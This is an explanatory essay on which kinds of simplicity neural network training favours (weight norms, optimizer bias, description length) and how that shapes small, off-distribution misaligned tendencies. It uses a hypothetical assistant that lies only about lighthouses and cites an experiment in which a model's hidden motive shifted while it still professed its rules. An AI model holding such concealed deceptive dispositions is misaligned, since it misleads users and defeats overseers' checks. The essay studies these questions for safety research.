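# Which kind of simplicity neural network training favours, and what that does to small misaligned tendencies

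## What training settles and what it leaves open

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural network training to arrive at simple solutions when more complicated ones would fit the data equally well. Researchers broadly accept that training has some such tendency, but they disagree about what "simple" should mean. The disagreement matters for AI safety because training data covers only some of the situations a deployed system will meet, and the bias helps determine how the system behaves in the rest.

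A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. A toy network may have a few dozen; large language models have billions. Training starts from random weights and a set of N examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ (an image, a question) with a wanted output yᵢ. The training loss is a single number for how far the network's outputs fall from the wanted ones, averaged over the examples:

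L(w) = (1/N) · Σᵢ error(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here w stands for all the weights together and f(xᵢ; w) for the output they produce. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The constant η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the gradient noisy.

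Suppose an assistant answers falsely about lighthouses and honestly about everything else. If the training examples contain no questions about lighthouses, it has the same training loss as an assistant that is always honest, so the loss doesn't determine which of the two gradient descent produces.

### Many weight settings, one loss

A function with two weights shows how training can settle a model's outputs on the training data but leave its outputs elsewhere open. Let f(x) = ax + bx³, and train it on three points, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any a and b that add up to 1 fit all three points perfectly. These fits give different outputs at x = 2, which is off-distribution (unlike the inputs seen in training). The straight line (a = 1, b = 0) gives 2, the pure cubic (a = 0, b = 1) gives 8, and the mixture a = 2, b = −1 gives −4.

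Training data doesn't fully determine how a large network behaves on other inputs. Isola's slides for an MIT course (*Lecture 6*, 2024) reproduce a well-known experiment in which researchers gave training images random labels. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on those images, and 9.78% on new ones, which is chance with ten classes. A network flexible enough to do this can also fit correctly labelled data in many ways, most of which don't work on new data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The team trained image, language and medical models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models matched on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests designed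 to probe behaviour elsewhere.

Copies of a model trained on the same data can differ widely on unfamiliar inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentence. On a simple unfamiliar kind (does "the doctor visited the lawyer" imply that the lawyer visited the doctor?), their scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

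Full pretraining runs look steadier than that. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty runs of models with up to 410 million weights and finds highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, with some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) finds that models differing only in seed grow sharply more alike early in training, then diverge, and later slowly converge again if they are large enough. Agreement was weakest on infrequent words. A rare subject such as lighthouses is likely to involve such words, so agreement on average text is only weak evidence that models would agree on that subject.

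### What else training favours

Explicit regularization is a penalty that developers add to the loss. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where λ is a small constant and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the two-weight example, a slight penalty of this kind selects a = b = ½ among the perfect fits, and the prediction at x = 2 becomes 5. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses polynomials with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. If the penalty grows tenfold with each extra power, it selects a ≈ 0.99 and b ≈ 0.01, and the prediction is about 2.06. Both penalties discourage large weights, but the resulting predictions at x = 2, which the data doesn't cover, differ by almost 3.

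Implicit regularization is a preference among equally good solutions that doesn't come from a term in the loss. It can come from the optimizer (the exact rule for updating the weights), noise, the starting point or the architecture. In the two-weight example, the gradient always pushes a and b by the same amount, so a − b never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), just as if there had been a penalty, while training that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2, −1). Isola's slides give the general result for linear models, which is that gradient descent from near zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm. They add that noisy or large steps tend to move training out of narrow valleys in the loss. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three image tasks in sequence from the same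 starting weights. With the optimizer Shampoo, the network's internal representations used fewer dimensions than with two standard alternatives, and it forgot less of the earlier tasks. In *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, the choice of optimizer determined which function the model learned even where test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

Grokking is a network's sudden success on unseen inputs long after it has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues coined the term in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer to fill in the blanks in tables for operations such as division modulo a prime. In their best-known run, the network took 1,000 times as many steps to start beating chance on the missing entries as it had taken to fit the entries it saw. That run used no weight decay, but in other runs weight decay more than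 halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other interventions. The role of weight decay has been disputed since, and Gning and Dohmatob proved in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) that grokking can occur without it in a simple model with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones.

Once the loss has levelled off, whatever else training favours determines where the weights go. Grokking is a visible example of this more general pattern. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a precise form of it for small weight decay under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. At first the weights move almost as if there were no weight decay, and quickly settle onto a connected set of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength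 of the weight decay, they begin to drift along that set in the direction that reduces their norm. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches much the same result for the set of zero-loss solutions.

The two-weight example shows the drift. Suppose training has reached (2, −1) and a slight weight decay is on. The sum a + b stays very close to 1, because any departure raises the loss, while the difference a − b shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so the weights move towards (½, ½). The training loss hardly changes as they move, but the prediction at x = 2 climbs from −4 to nearly 5, passing the straight line's prediction of 2 on the way.

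The theorem assumes that the weights would stay bounded without the penalty, which rules out classification problems that the network can separate perfectly. Developers of large language models also tend to stop training while the loss is still falling slowly, so for those systems the split into a fast phase and a slow one is an idealization. Weight decay is only one source of drift. Boursier and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which noise from random batches moves the weights along the same kind of set.

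### Small misaligned tendencies

A disposition is what a network would do on a given kind of input, whether or not it ever receives that input. An assistant that would lie about lighthouses has that disposition even if nobody ever asks about them. A small misaligned tendency is a disposition to act against the developers' intentions that adds little or nothing to the training loss. "Small" refers to this increase in loss, and the harm could still be large if the rare subject were the assistant's own faults instead of lighthouses.

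Such a tendency is dormant if it is never active on the training data, and exercised if it is active on some of it. If the examples include no lighthouse questions, the assistant's tendency is dormant, and no term of the loss depends on its lighthouse answers. If one example in a million is a lighthouse question, the tendency is exercised. When the wanted answer is truthful, the lie raises the loss by only a millionth of the error on that example. When the wanted answer contains the same false statement, the lie doesn't raise the loss at all, so a tendency can be exercised in training without being penalised.

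What training does to a tendency can depend heavily on whether the data penalizes it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models chose ships for trading runs. One model had first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another had read about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice, so the loss penalized neither motive. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the training examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut the first model's rate to 13%. It still endorsed the charter about as often in ordinary conversation, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed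 the change. The experiment is weak evidence about simplicity, because the loss on the replacement examples directly favoured profit. It does show that a claim about what training does to a tendency needs to specify what the data contains.

Suppose the developers keep training the assistant on data that still does little or nothing to discourage the lie. The tendency could be erased, so that the assistant tells the truth about lighthouses as it does about everything else. It could be preserved, so that the assistant still lies only about lighthouses. Or it could spread, so that the assistant begins to lie about harbours and ships as well, or about any subject on which it expects not to be caught. The training loss could stay exactly the same in all three cases.

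### Four measures and three questions

Beyond a low loss, training could favour any of several properties that people call simplicity. Parameter norm is the total size of the weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a function, or a network's weights to a stated precision. Flatness is how little the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. A fourth measure is the number of elementary operations in a network's circuits, or the number of separate mechanisms. Circuits are the parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation. Isola's lecture mentions versions of all four measures and describes the right measure of complexity for deep learning as "still an open question".

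Part of the difficulty is that people use such a measure to answer three different questions, and often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Which measure of simplicity training reduces depends on the set-up, and finding out requires tracking the weights. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay. Their weight norm rose throughout training, yet they still came to succeed on unseen inputs. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes a network trained with a penalty on the sum of its weights' absolute values. The usual norm, which is built from the squares of the weights, rose while the network learned to add correctly on new inputs.

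A quantity can fall during training without explaining why a network succeeds on unseen data. Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem about shrinking norms does not by itself imply any improvement on new inputs. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, too much shrinking does harm. When the useful signal was weak, a weight decay of 0.001 kept the network from ever reaching 95% accuracy on new data. A measure can also explain success without being something that training favours. Wilson defends description length with a bound under which error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the model's compressed size. The bound holds for any coding scheme fixed in advance, even one unrelated to how the training algorithm works, so it would apply equally to a network that was compressible by luck.

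It is unclear which measure of simplicity describes a system's goals, and the training data alone may not determine those goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but would produce different behaviour elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created an example by fine-tuning two copies of a language model on identical statements of taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had earlier been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics.

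Training that favours simplicity will not necessarily pick the simpler goal, because the four measures apply to a network's weights, its parts or its behaviour as a whole, and the goal may make up very little of that. "Tell the truth" and "tell the truth except about lighthouses" differ by a few words in English, and an assistant needs the same enormous store of knowledge to act on either. How the exception affects weight norm, bits, flatness or circuits depends on how the network represents it.

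## Parameter norm: small weights

Parameter norm is the easiest of the four measures to compute, and developers deliberately reduce it through weight decay. However, there are several ways to add up the sizes of the weights, and the choice can change which of two networks counts as simpler.

### Three norms and one update

For a network with weights w = (w₁, …, w_d), the usual norms are:

L1: ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|

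L2: ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

L∞ ("L-infinity"): ‖w‖∞ = the largest of |w₁|, …, |w_d|

Under L1, one weight of size 3 counts as much as three weights of size 1. Under L2, it counts as much as nine weights of size 1, because L2 squares each weight. Under L∞, only the largest weight counts, so a network with a weight of size 3 can have any number of others up to that size without increasing the norm. "The norm" without a label usually means L2.

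The general weight-decay update is:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Here u is the step the optimizer computes, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, decay shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step, before the optimizer's change. In plain gradient descent, u is the gradient ∇L(w), and weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty.

That equivalence fails for AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. AdamW is a variant of Adam, which divides each weight's averaged gradient by the recent size of that gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as far per step as weights with large ones. If developers add an L2 penalty to the loss under Adam, the penalty's gradient goes through the same division and no longer shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. AdamW avoids this by shrinking the weights separately, without the division. It was unclear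 for years what AdamW minimizes, if anything, and the partial answer now available involves a different norm.

### Fitting first, shrinking later

Under the two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues, the weights first settle on a set of solutions and then, over a time of order 1/λ, drift along it towards a smaller norm. Both phases follow from the equation for gradient flow with an L2 penalty:

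dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw

At the start, the gradient of the loss is large and λw is tiny. As λ goes to zero, the path over any fixed stretch of time approaches the path without decay, so it heads for the same solution.

Once the weights are there, only the decay term is left to move them. Measuring time in units of 1/λ makes the slow phase easier to see. With τ = λt, the same equation reads

dw/dτ = −w − (1/λ)∇L(w)

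The loss term now carries the huge factor 1/λ, so it corrects any departure from the set of perfect fits almost at once. It cancels the part of −w that points off the set and leaves the part that points along it, so the weights slide along the set in whichever direction reduces their norm fastest. Musat proved that close to the set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the loss can hold the weights on the set without pushing them along it.

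The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, which rules out ReLU networks (their units output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero), although Boursier and colleagues saw the same two phases in a small ReLU network. Without weight decay, the weights must stay bounded. The set of solutions must be a smooth surface without corners or crossings, and the loss must curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leads away from that surface.

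The weights are also guaranteed only to approach points where no small move along the set reduces the norm to first order. A curved set can have several such points, and the one training reaches may not have the smallest norm on the set.

### Three weights and one example

Musat illustrates the drift with a model that has three weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and a single training example with input (1, 1, 1) and target output 3. Every choice of weights with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3 fits the example perfectly, and these choices form a plane. Musat trained the model from four starting points. Each time, the weights moved to the plane and then straight towards (1, 1, 1).

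The slow phase has a simple formula here. If the weights reach the plane at (3, 0, 0), they then follow

w(t) = (1, 1, 1) + (2, −1, −1) · e^(−λt)

After a time of 1/λ they are at about (1.74, 0.63, 0.63). Other measures of size would rank the two ends of this path differently:

| | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm | 9 | 3 |
| L1 norm | 3 | 3 |
| L∞ norm | 3 | 1 |
| Number of non-zero weights | 1 | 3 |
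| Answer on the new input (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |

The solution (1, 1, 1) has the smaller L2 and L∞ norms, (3, 0, 0) has fewer non-zero weights, and the two have the same L1 norm. They agree on the training example but give answers of 1 and 3 on the input (1, 0, 0), so the choice of which norm to minimise also affects off-distribution behaviour. Minimising the L2 norm leads to the right answer if the rule behind the data is "add the three numbers", but to the wrong one if the rule is "triple the first number".

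Suppose the three inputs are cues that always occur together in training, and the output is how strongly the network shows some unwanted response. The L2 solution gives a third of the full response to any one cue alone. A solution with one non-zero weight gives the full response to one cue and none to the other two. A small L2 norm can therefore spread a response across more cues and make it weaker for each, while sparsity can limit it to fewer cues at full strength.

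A small change in the training input breaks the tie under L1. If the input is (1.1, 1, 1) instead, the first weight produces slightly more output per unit of size, so the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm is (2.73, 0, 0). The perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm hardly changes, at about (1.03, 0.93, 0.93).

Changing how the network is built can turn one of these preferences into the other. If each weight wᵢ becomes a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, the model can compute exactly the same functions as before, but weight decay now acts on u and v. For a product of size p, the penalty (u² + v²)/2 is smallest when both factors have size √p, and it then equals p. An L2 penalty on the factors therefore amounts to an L1 penalty on the products, and the smallest-norm solution for the input (1.1, 1, 1) becomes the sparse one. A preference for small weights can therefore favour different functions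 depending on how the network is built.

The same arithmetic works for whole matrices. Boursier and colleagues generated a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that it is a sum of three simple patterns. They trained a product of two matrices to reproduce half of its entries, with a weight decay of 0.001. The product soon fitted those entries, but it contained many patterns and had large errors on the hidden half. Over the slow phase, all but three of the patterns faded and the product came to match the original matrix. The L2 norm of the two factors fell throughout that phase. Penalising that norm acts as a penalty on the summed strengths of the product's patterns, which is called the nuclear norm.

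### How training can favour a small norm without a penalty

In classification, a preference for small weights can appear without weight decay, even though the weights grow without limit. Suppose a network is trained on labels y of +1 or −1 with the loss Σᵢ e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ; w)), which is small when every output has the right sign and a large magnitude. Suppose also that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α. Once it classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights always reduces the loss, so the norm keeps rising.

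The useful quantity is the direction of the weights, and the margin measures how good a direction is:

γ(w) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; w/‖w‖)

The margin is the network's score on its worst training example after rescaling the weights to norm 1. The weight direction with the largest margin is also the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. Maximizing the margin therefore minimizes the norm relative to the network's confidence.

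Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved in *Flavors of Margin* that training increases this quantity. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every example correctly, a smoothed version of the margin never falls. If the direction of the weights settles, it settles on a KKT point, which is a point that passes the standard first-order test for an optimum. As in the two-phase theorem, a KKT point need not be the best one, and Tsilivis and colleagues cite earlier work on networks where such points are not even locally optimal.

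The three-weight model shows this preference and how weak it can be. Suppose the input (1, 1, 1) has the label +1. The L2 margin is 1 in the direction of (3, 0, 0) and √3, or about 1.73, in the direction of (1, 1, 1). Gradient descent from (3, 0, 0) adds the same amount to all three weights at each step, so after a total increase of s the weights are (3 + s, s, s), and their direction tends towards (1, 1, 1). But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so s grows only with the logarithm of time. After a million steps with η = 1, the weights are roughly (7, 4, 4), and the first is still 47% of the total, compared with a third in the limit. Weight decay would have shrunk the same imbalance exponentially. So even if a proof shows that training favours a solution in the limit, a real run may not get close to it.

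### The optimizer determines which norm

Tsilivis and colleagues' theorem covers a family of training methods called steepest descent. Each method takes the step of a given size that reduces the loss most, but they measure step size with different norms. The L2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent. The L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the L∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down.

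The three-weight model with the input (1.1, 1, 1) and the wanted output 3 shows the consequence. Starting from zero with no penalty, the methods reach three different perfect fits:

| Method | Norm for step size | Final weights | Answer on (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | L1 | (2.73, 0, 0) | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent | L2 | (1.03, 0.93, 0.93) | 1.03 |
| Sign descent | L∞ | (0.97, 0.97, 0.97) | 0.97 |

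In this example, each method reaches the fit that is smallest in its own norm. The theorem gives the corresponding result for homogeneous classifiers, where each method increases the margin defined with its own norm.

Developers of large models mostly use AdamW, and more recently Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the strengths of the patterns in each update. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin results to such methods. Gradient descent with momentum (a running average of past gradients) favours a large L2 margin, and Adam favours a large L∞ margin. Muon favours a margin based on the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. In their experiments, too, the optimizer determined which margin training maximized. (Tsilivis and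 colleagues name margins by a different convention, so what they call an L1 margin is Gronich and Vardi's L∞ margin.)

An earlier proof reached a different conclusion about Adam, that it favours the L2 margin, as gradient descent does. The results differ because of a tiny constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid division by zero. If training continued indefinitely, gradients would shrink until this constant dominated, and Adam would behave like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because they consider it negligible throughout a realistic run. That makes their result the better guide to practice, though its other conditions are strict. The step size must decay in a particular way, the direction of the weights must converge, and the network must be smooth and homogeneous. Transformers, the networks behind language models, aren't homogeneous.

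Weight decay, with coefficient λ, changes the result again. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when every step uses all the training data, it converges to a KKT point of a constrained problem: minimize the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) derived a corresponding result for Muon in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, with the limit on the spectral norm of each weight matrix.

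A limit on size is a weaker constraint than a penalty on size. With λ = 0.1 the cap is 10, and both (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are inside it, so Xie and Li's conditions don't favour either. AdamW still drifts to (1, 1, 1) in the three-weight example, because all three weights have the same gradient and so receive the same update, while the decay multiplies the differences between them by 1 − ηλ at each step, which shrinks them. But no general theorem for AdamW matches the two-phase result for gradient flow.

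The timescale is also less certain. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that under AdamW the weights of a small network contracted at a rate of 0.00141 per step when ηλ was 0.001. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tests a formula for the grokking delay. In theory, one constant in the formula is 1 for plain stochastic gradient descent, but its measured values under AdamW ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the network. The drift appears under AdamW too, but nobody has yet derived its speed from first principles.

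How decay is applied can also change the outcome. In *Cautious Weight Decay*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a "cautious" version that shrinks a weight only when the optimizer's own step would also move it towards zero. They show that training then moves along the set of solutions until it can no longer shrink any weight without enlarging another. In the three-weight example, (3, 0, 0) already meets that condition, so cautious decay would leave it unchanged, whereas standard decay would move it to (1, 1, 1).

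### A case where every norm grows

The norm that training minimizes varies a lot with the optimizer and the architecture. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) proved that in some set-ups training doesn't minimize any norm.

Their example is a 2-by-2 table of numbers. The network is trained on three entries: 1 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. The top-left entry, z, is hidden, so it is the part of the network's behaviour that the data doesn't determine. The network is a product of two or more matrices, trained by gradient flow without any penalty. Among the perfect fits, all the standard matrix norms are smallest at z = 0.

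Whether training can get there depends on the determinant of the table, which is the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. Every perfect fit has determinant z · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. About half of all random starts have a positive determinant, and in this set-up gradient flow never changes its sign. These runs can therefore approach a perfect fit but never reach it. To keep the determinant positive, z times the small remaining error at the bottom right must stay larger than the product of the other two entries, which is close to 1. By the time all three visible entries are within 0.01 of their targets, z must be at least 98 in size. As the loss goes to zero, the size of z goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the table.

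Instead, a continuous version of the rank falls as z grows, and the table gets closer to a single pattern. Razin and Cohen conclude that rank may describe the preference better than any norm does. If so, the preference would depend more on the number of parts than on their total size.

The result disproves the general claim, but its scope is limited. It assumes no weight decay. Any L2 penalty on the factors would grow without bound as z did, so training would have to keep z finite. The result also depends on the bottom-right entry being exactly zero. If that entry is small but non-zero, Razin and Cohen prove only that the norm must reach some finite size, which falls as the entry grows. The example still shows that a smallest-norm rule can badly mispredict behaviour that the data leaves open, even in a linear network.

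### Normalization layers

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If a weight matrix W feeds directly into such a layer, multiplying all of W by a positive constant c doesn't change the output, so the loss L satisfies L(cW) = L(W). This property, called scale invariance, is a serious problem for parameter norm as a measure of simplicity, because a developer could shrink W a thousandfold without changing the function the network computes.

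Weight decay has a different role in such a layer. Shrinking every entry of W by the same factor doesn't change the function, so only the direction of W matters. The gradient is perpendicular to W, because moving along W has no effect on the loss. Each gradient step therefore makes W slightly longer, and weight decay shortens it again. The length of W determines how far each step turns it. For optimizers such as Adam, the turn is about η/‖W‖, called the effective learning rate. Weight decay keeps ‖W‖ down, so each step continues to turn the weights by a useful amount.

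Part of the norm argument survives this objection. A scale-invariant layer depends on the relative sizes of its weights, which weight decay still affects in combination with the gradient. Training rebuilds the weights that its examples use, while weights that no example uses only shrink, so their share of the layer falls (how long this takes for a dormant tendency is a later question). Transformers are also only partly scale-invariant. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons, including that each block adds its output to an unnormalized running total and that normalization layers usually have adjustable gains.

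### What weight decay does in language models

Liu and colleagues found that in language models, too, weight decay affects the loss mainly through the effective learning rate. They trained a model with 124 million parameters once with a weight decay of 0.1 and once with none. With the same schedule of step sizes, the loss curves differed substantially. They then adjusted only the step size of the run without decay, so that its effective learning rate matched the other run's throughout. The curves then differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 difference caused by changing the random starting weights. They also made 26 comparisons in which they set the norms directly, across several architectures and optimizers and up to a billion parameters. The average gap was below 0.005 in every comparison.

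In another experiment, letting the norm grow faster than usual late in training reduced the effective learning rate and improved the final loss. If small weights were valuable in themselves, the loss should have got worse.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that weight decay helps pretraining by finding small-norm solutions. We can conclude much less from them about dispositions. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss, and note that runs with matching loss curves may still differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on later tasks. Two networks with the same loss can behave very differently off-distribution, so the finding doesn't settle whether weight decay changes what a model would do there.

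*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, by Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), suggests that weight decay affects more than the loss. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different decay strengths and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. One model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with the default decay of 0.1 and 2.706 with a decay of 1.0, but the version with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Other pairs with similar losses also differed after fine-tuning. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text.

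Han and colleagues also measured the rank of attention matrices in their models. In a transformer, the matrix that determines which words attend to which is a product of two trained matrices, so an L2 penalty on the factors should reduce the rank of the product, as it did in the completion of the 20-by-20 table. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved that rank. But the default of 0.1 left the matrices close to full rank, and a second kind of attention matrix barely changed even at 1.0. At ordinary settings, weight decay therefore seems to simplify these matrices only weakly. The main runs varied the decay but not the nominal step size, so differences in effective learning rate may explain some of the differences between models. In further runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, Han and colleagues varied the step size as well, and stronger decay still led to better results after fine-tuning.

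Weight decay looks more like a true simplicity preference when training repeats a small amount of data many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text, repeated 8 to 16 times in the best runs. At standard settings, larger models overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on new text than one with 600 million. With well-tuned decay, each increase in model size lowered the loss on new text. The best decay strength was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, the latter more than 30 times the usual value.

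Two later studies find the same dependence on data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best decay for a model with 30 million parameters rose as high as 1.6 when the data was repeated many times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that stronger decay only does harm when data is abundant and the model trains on it once, and that the best value rises as data becomes scarce. Developers who tune for loss will therefore apply much more pressure towards small weights in some training runs than in others. A small tendency that fades under heavy decay and many repetitions could survive a single pass with the default decay.

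## Description length: short programs

Description length can apply to the function itself, whereas parameter norm partly reflects how the network is built. An exception to a rule usually makes the description longer.

### Programs, errors and priors

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes f. For a string of characters, it is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A string of a million ones has a very short program ("print '1' a million times"), while a typical random string of a million bits has no program much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute K in general, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which programs ever finish. Compression gives an upper limit on K, since a compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a program that prints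 the original.

A short program is no use if it gets the data wrong. A two-part code therefore adds the bits for the model to the bits for its errors:

total bits = K(f) − log₂ P(training outputs | training inputs, f)

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain two-part codes with an example in which Alice and Bob both have the training inputs, but only Alice has the outputs. She sends Bob a model, then the extra bits he needs to recover the outputs from the model's predictions. An output takes 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of ½, and 10 bits if the model gave it 1/1024. The length of this second part is the usual training loss of a language model, summed over the examples. A lookup table of the outputs would eliminate the second part but lengthen the first by the same amount, so memorizing saves no bits.

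Suppose the lighthouse exception adds 20 bits to the program. If the training data contains no lighthouse questions, the honest model's total description is 20 bits shorter. Now suppose the data does contain lighthouse questions, the wanted answers are false, and the honest model gives each of those answers a probability of 1/1024. The honest model then needs 10 more bits than the lying model to encode each answer. With two such examples the totals are equal, and with a third the lying model has the shorter description.

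Even very rare examples can have this effect. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a rule which saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average loss by only πΔ. If one example in a million is a lighthouse question, the improvement is 0.00001 bits per example. But a two-part code compares total lengths, so about three million training examples would be enough to favour the lie.

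Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a prior, which is a set of probabilities that a learner assigns before it sees any data. In its simplest form, the prior is

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

One way to define a prior over functions is to feed a computer random coin flips as its program. The first k flips match a particular k-bit program with probability 2^(−k), so each extra bit halves the probability. Under this prior, the function with the 20-bit exception is about a million times less likely than the same function without it. Choosing the most probable function after seeing the data is the same as minimizing the two-part code.

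Solomonoff's own method averages the predictions of all programs instead of choosing one. Its total loss exceeds that of the best program by at most about that program's length in bits. So a learner that at first gives little weight to a real exception that takes 20 bits to describe loses only about 20 extra bits before it learns to predict it. The method is uncomputable, but *From SLT to AIT* derives a weaker bound of the same kind for a computable version.

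### Bits for the function and bits for the weights

"Description length" can mean either K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f on every possible input, or the number of bits needed to store a network's weights precisely enough to keep the training loss about the same. A dormant lie about lighthouses adds to K(f), because a program for f has to reproduce the lie. But it may add nothing to the number of bits needed for the weights. If rounding some weights would remove the lie without changing the training loss, those weights can be stored in rounded form.

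DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, give a formal version of the second quantity. For a network with weights w and training loss L(w), it is

C(w) = min { K(w′) : |L(w′) − L(w)| < ε }

The formula gives the length of the shortest description of any weights w′ whose training loss is within ε of the original network's. Taken literally, it gives the same value to any two networks with the same training loss, such as an honest assistant and one with a dormant lie, because it minimises over the same set of weights for both.

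In practice, DeMoss and colleagues start from a network's actual weights, coarsen them and compress the result, so their estimates depend on how the network fits the data. A lie that training never triggers might survive the coarsening if it shares weights with useful behaviour. Even a lie that training does trigger could be lost, because their main measurements allowed coarsening to change the average loss by up to a tolerance of ε = 1. An exception that affects one training example in a million would have to change the loss on that example by a million to move the average by 1.

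DeMoss and colleagues used this measure to track networks during grokking on tasks such as multiplication modulo a prime. The description length rose while the networks memorized the training examples, then fell as they began to generalize to unseen ones. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their description length stayed high.

This fall in description length is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it may appear, because the networks had regularization designed to reduce description length. A weight that can range up to size R and has precision δ holds about log₂(R/δ) bits. Weight decay reduces R. Shrinking a weight's range from 1 to 0.1 at a precision of 0.001 saves about 3 of its 10 bits, but networks can still store information in the fine digits, and DeMoss and colleagues found that they do. They therefore added noise to the weights during training,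 which destroys fine detail, and penalized the number of dimensions each weight matrix effectively used.

The fall may also result from grokking instead of causing it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measures compression by counting the directions in each weight matrix that a network needs to keep its outputs nearly unchanged. Compression started after accuracy on unseen examples began to rise in all 45 runs of one comparison and for 28 of 29 seeds in another. Forcing the matrices to have low rank did not speed up grokking. Codes based on the local learning coefficient, which the next section defines, also measure the bits needed to describe the weights.

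### What random weights compute

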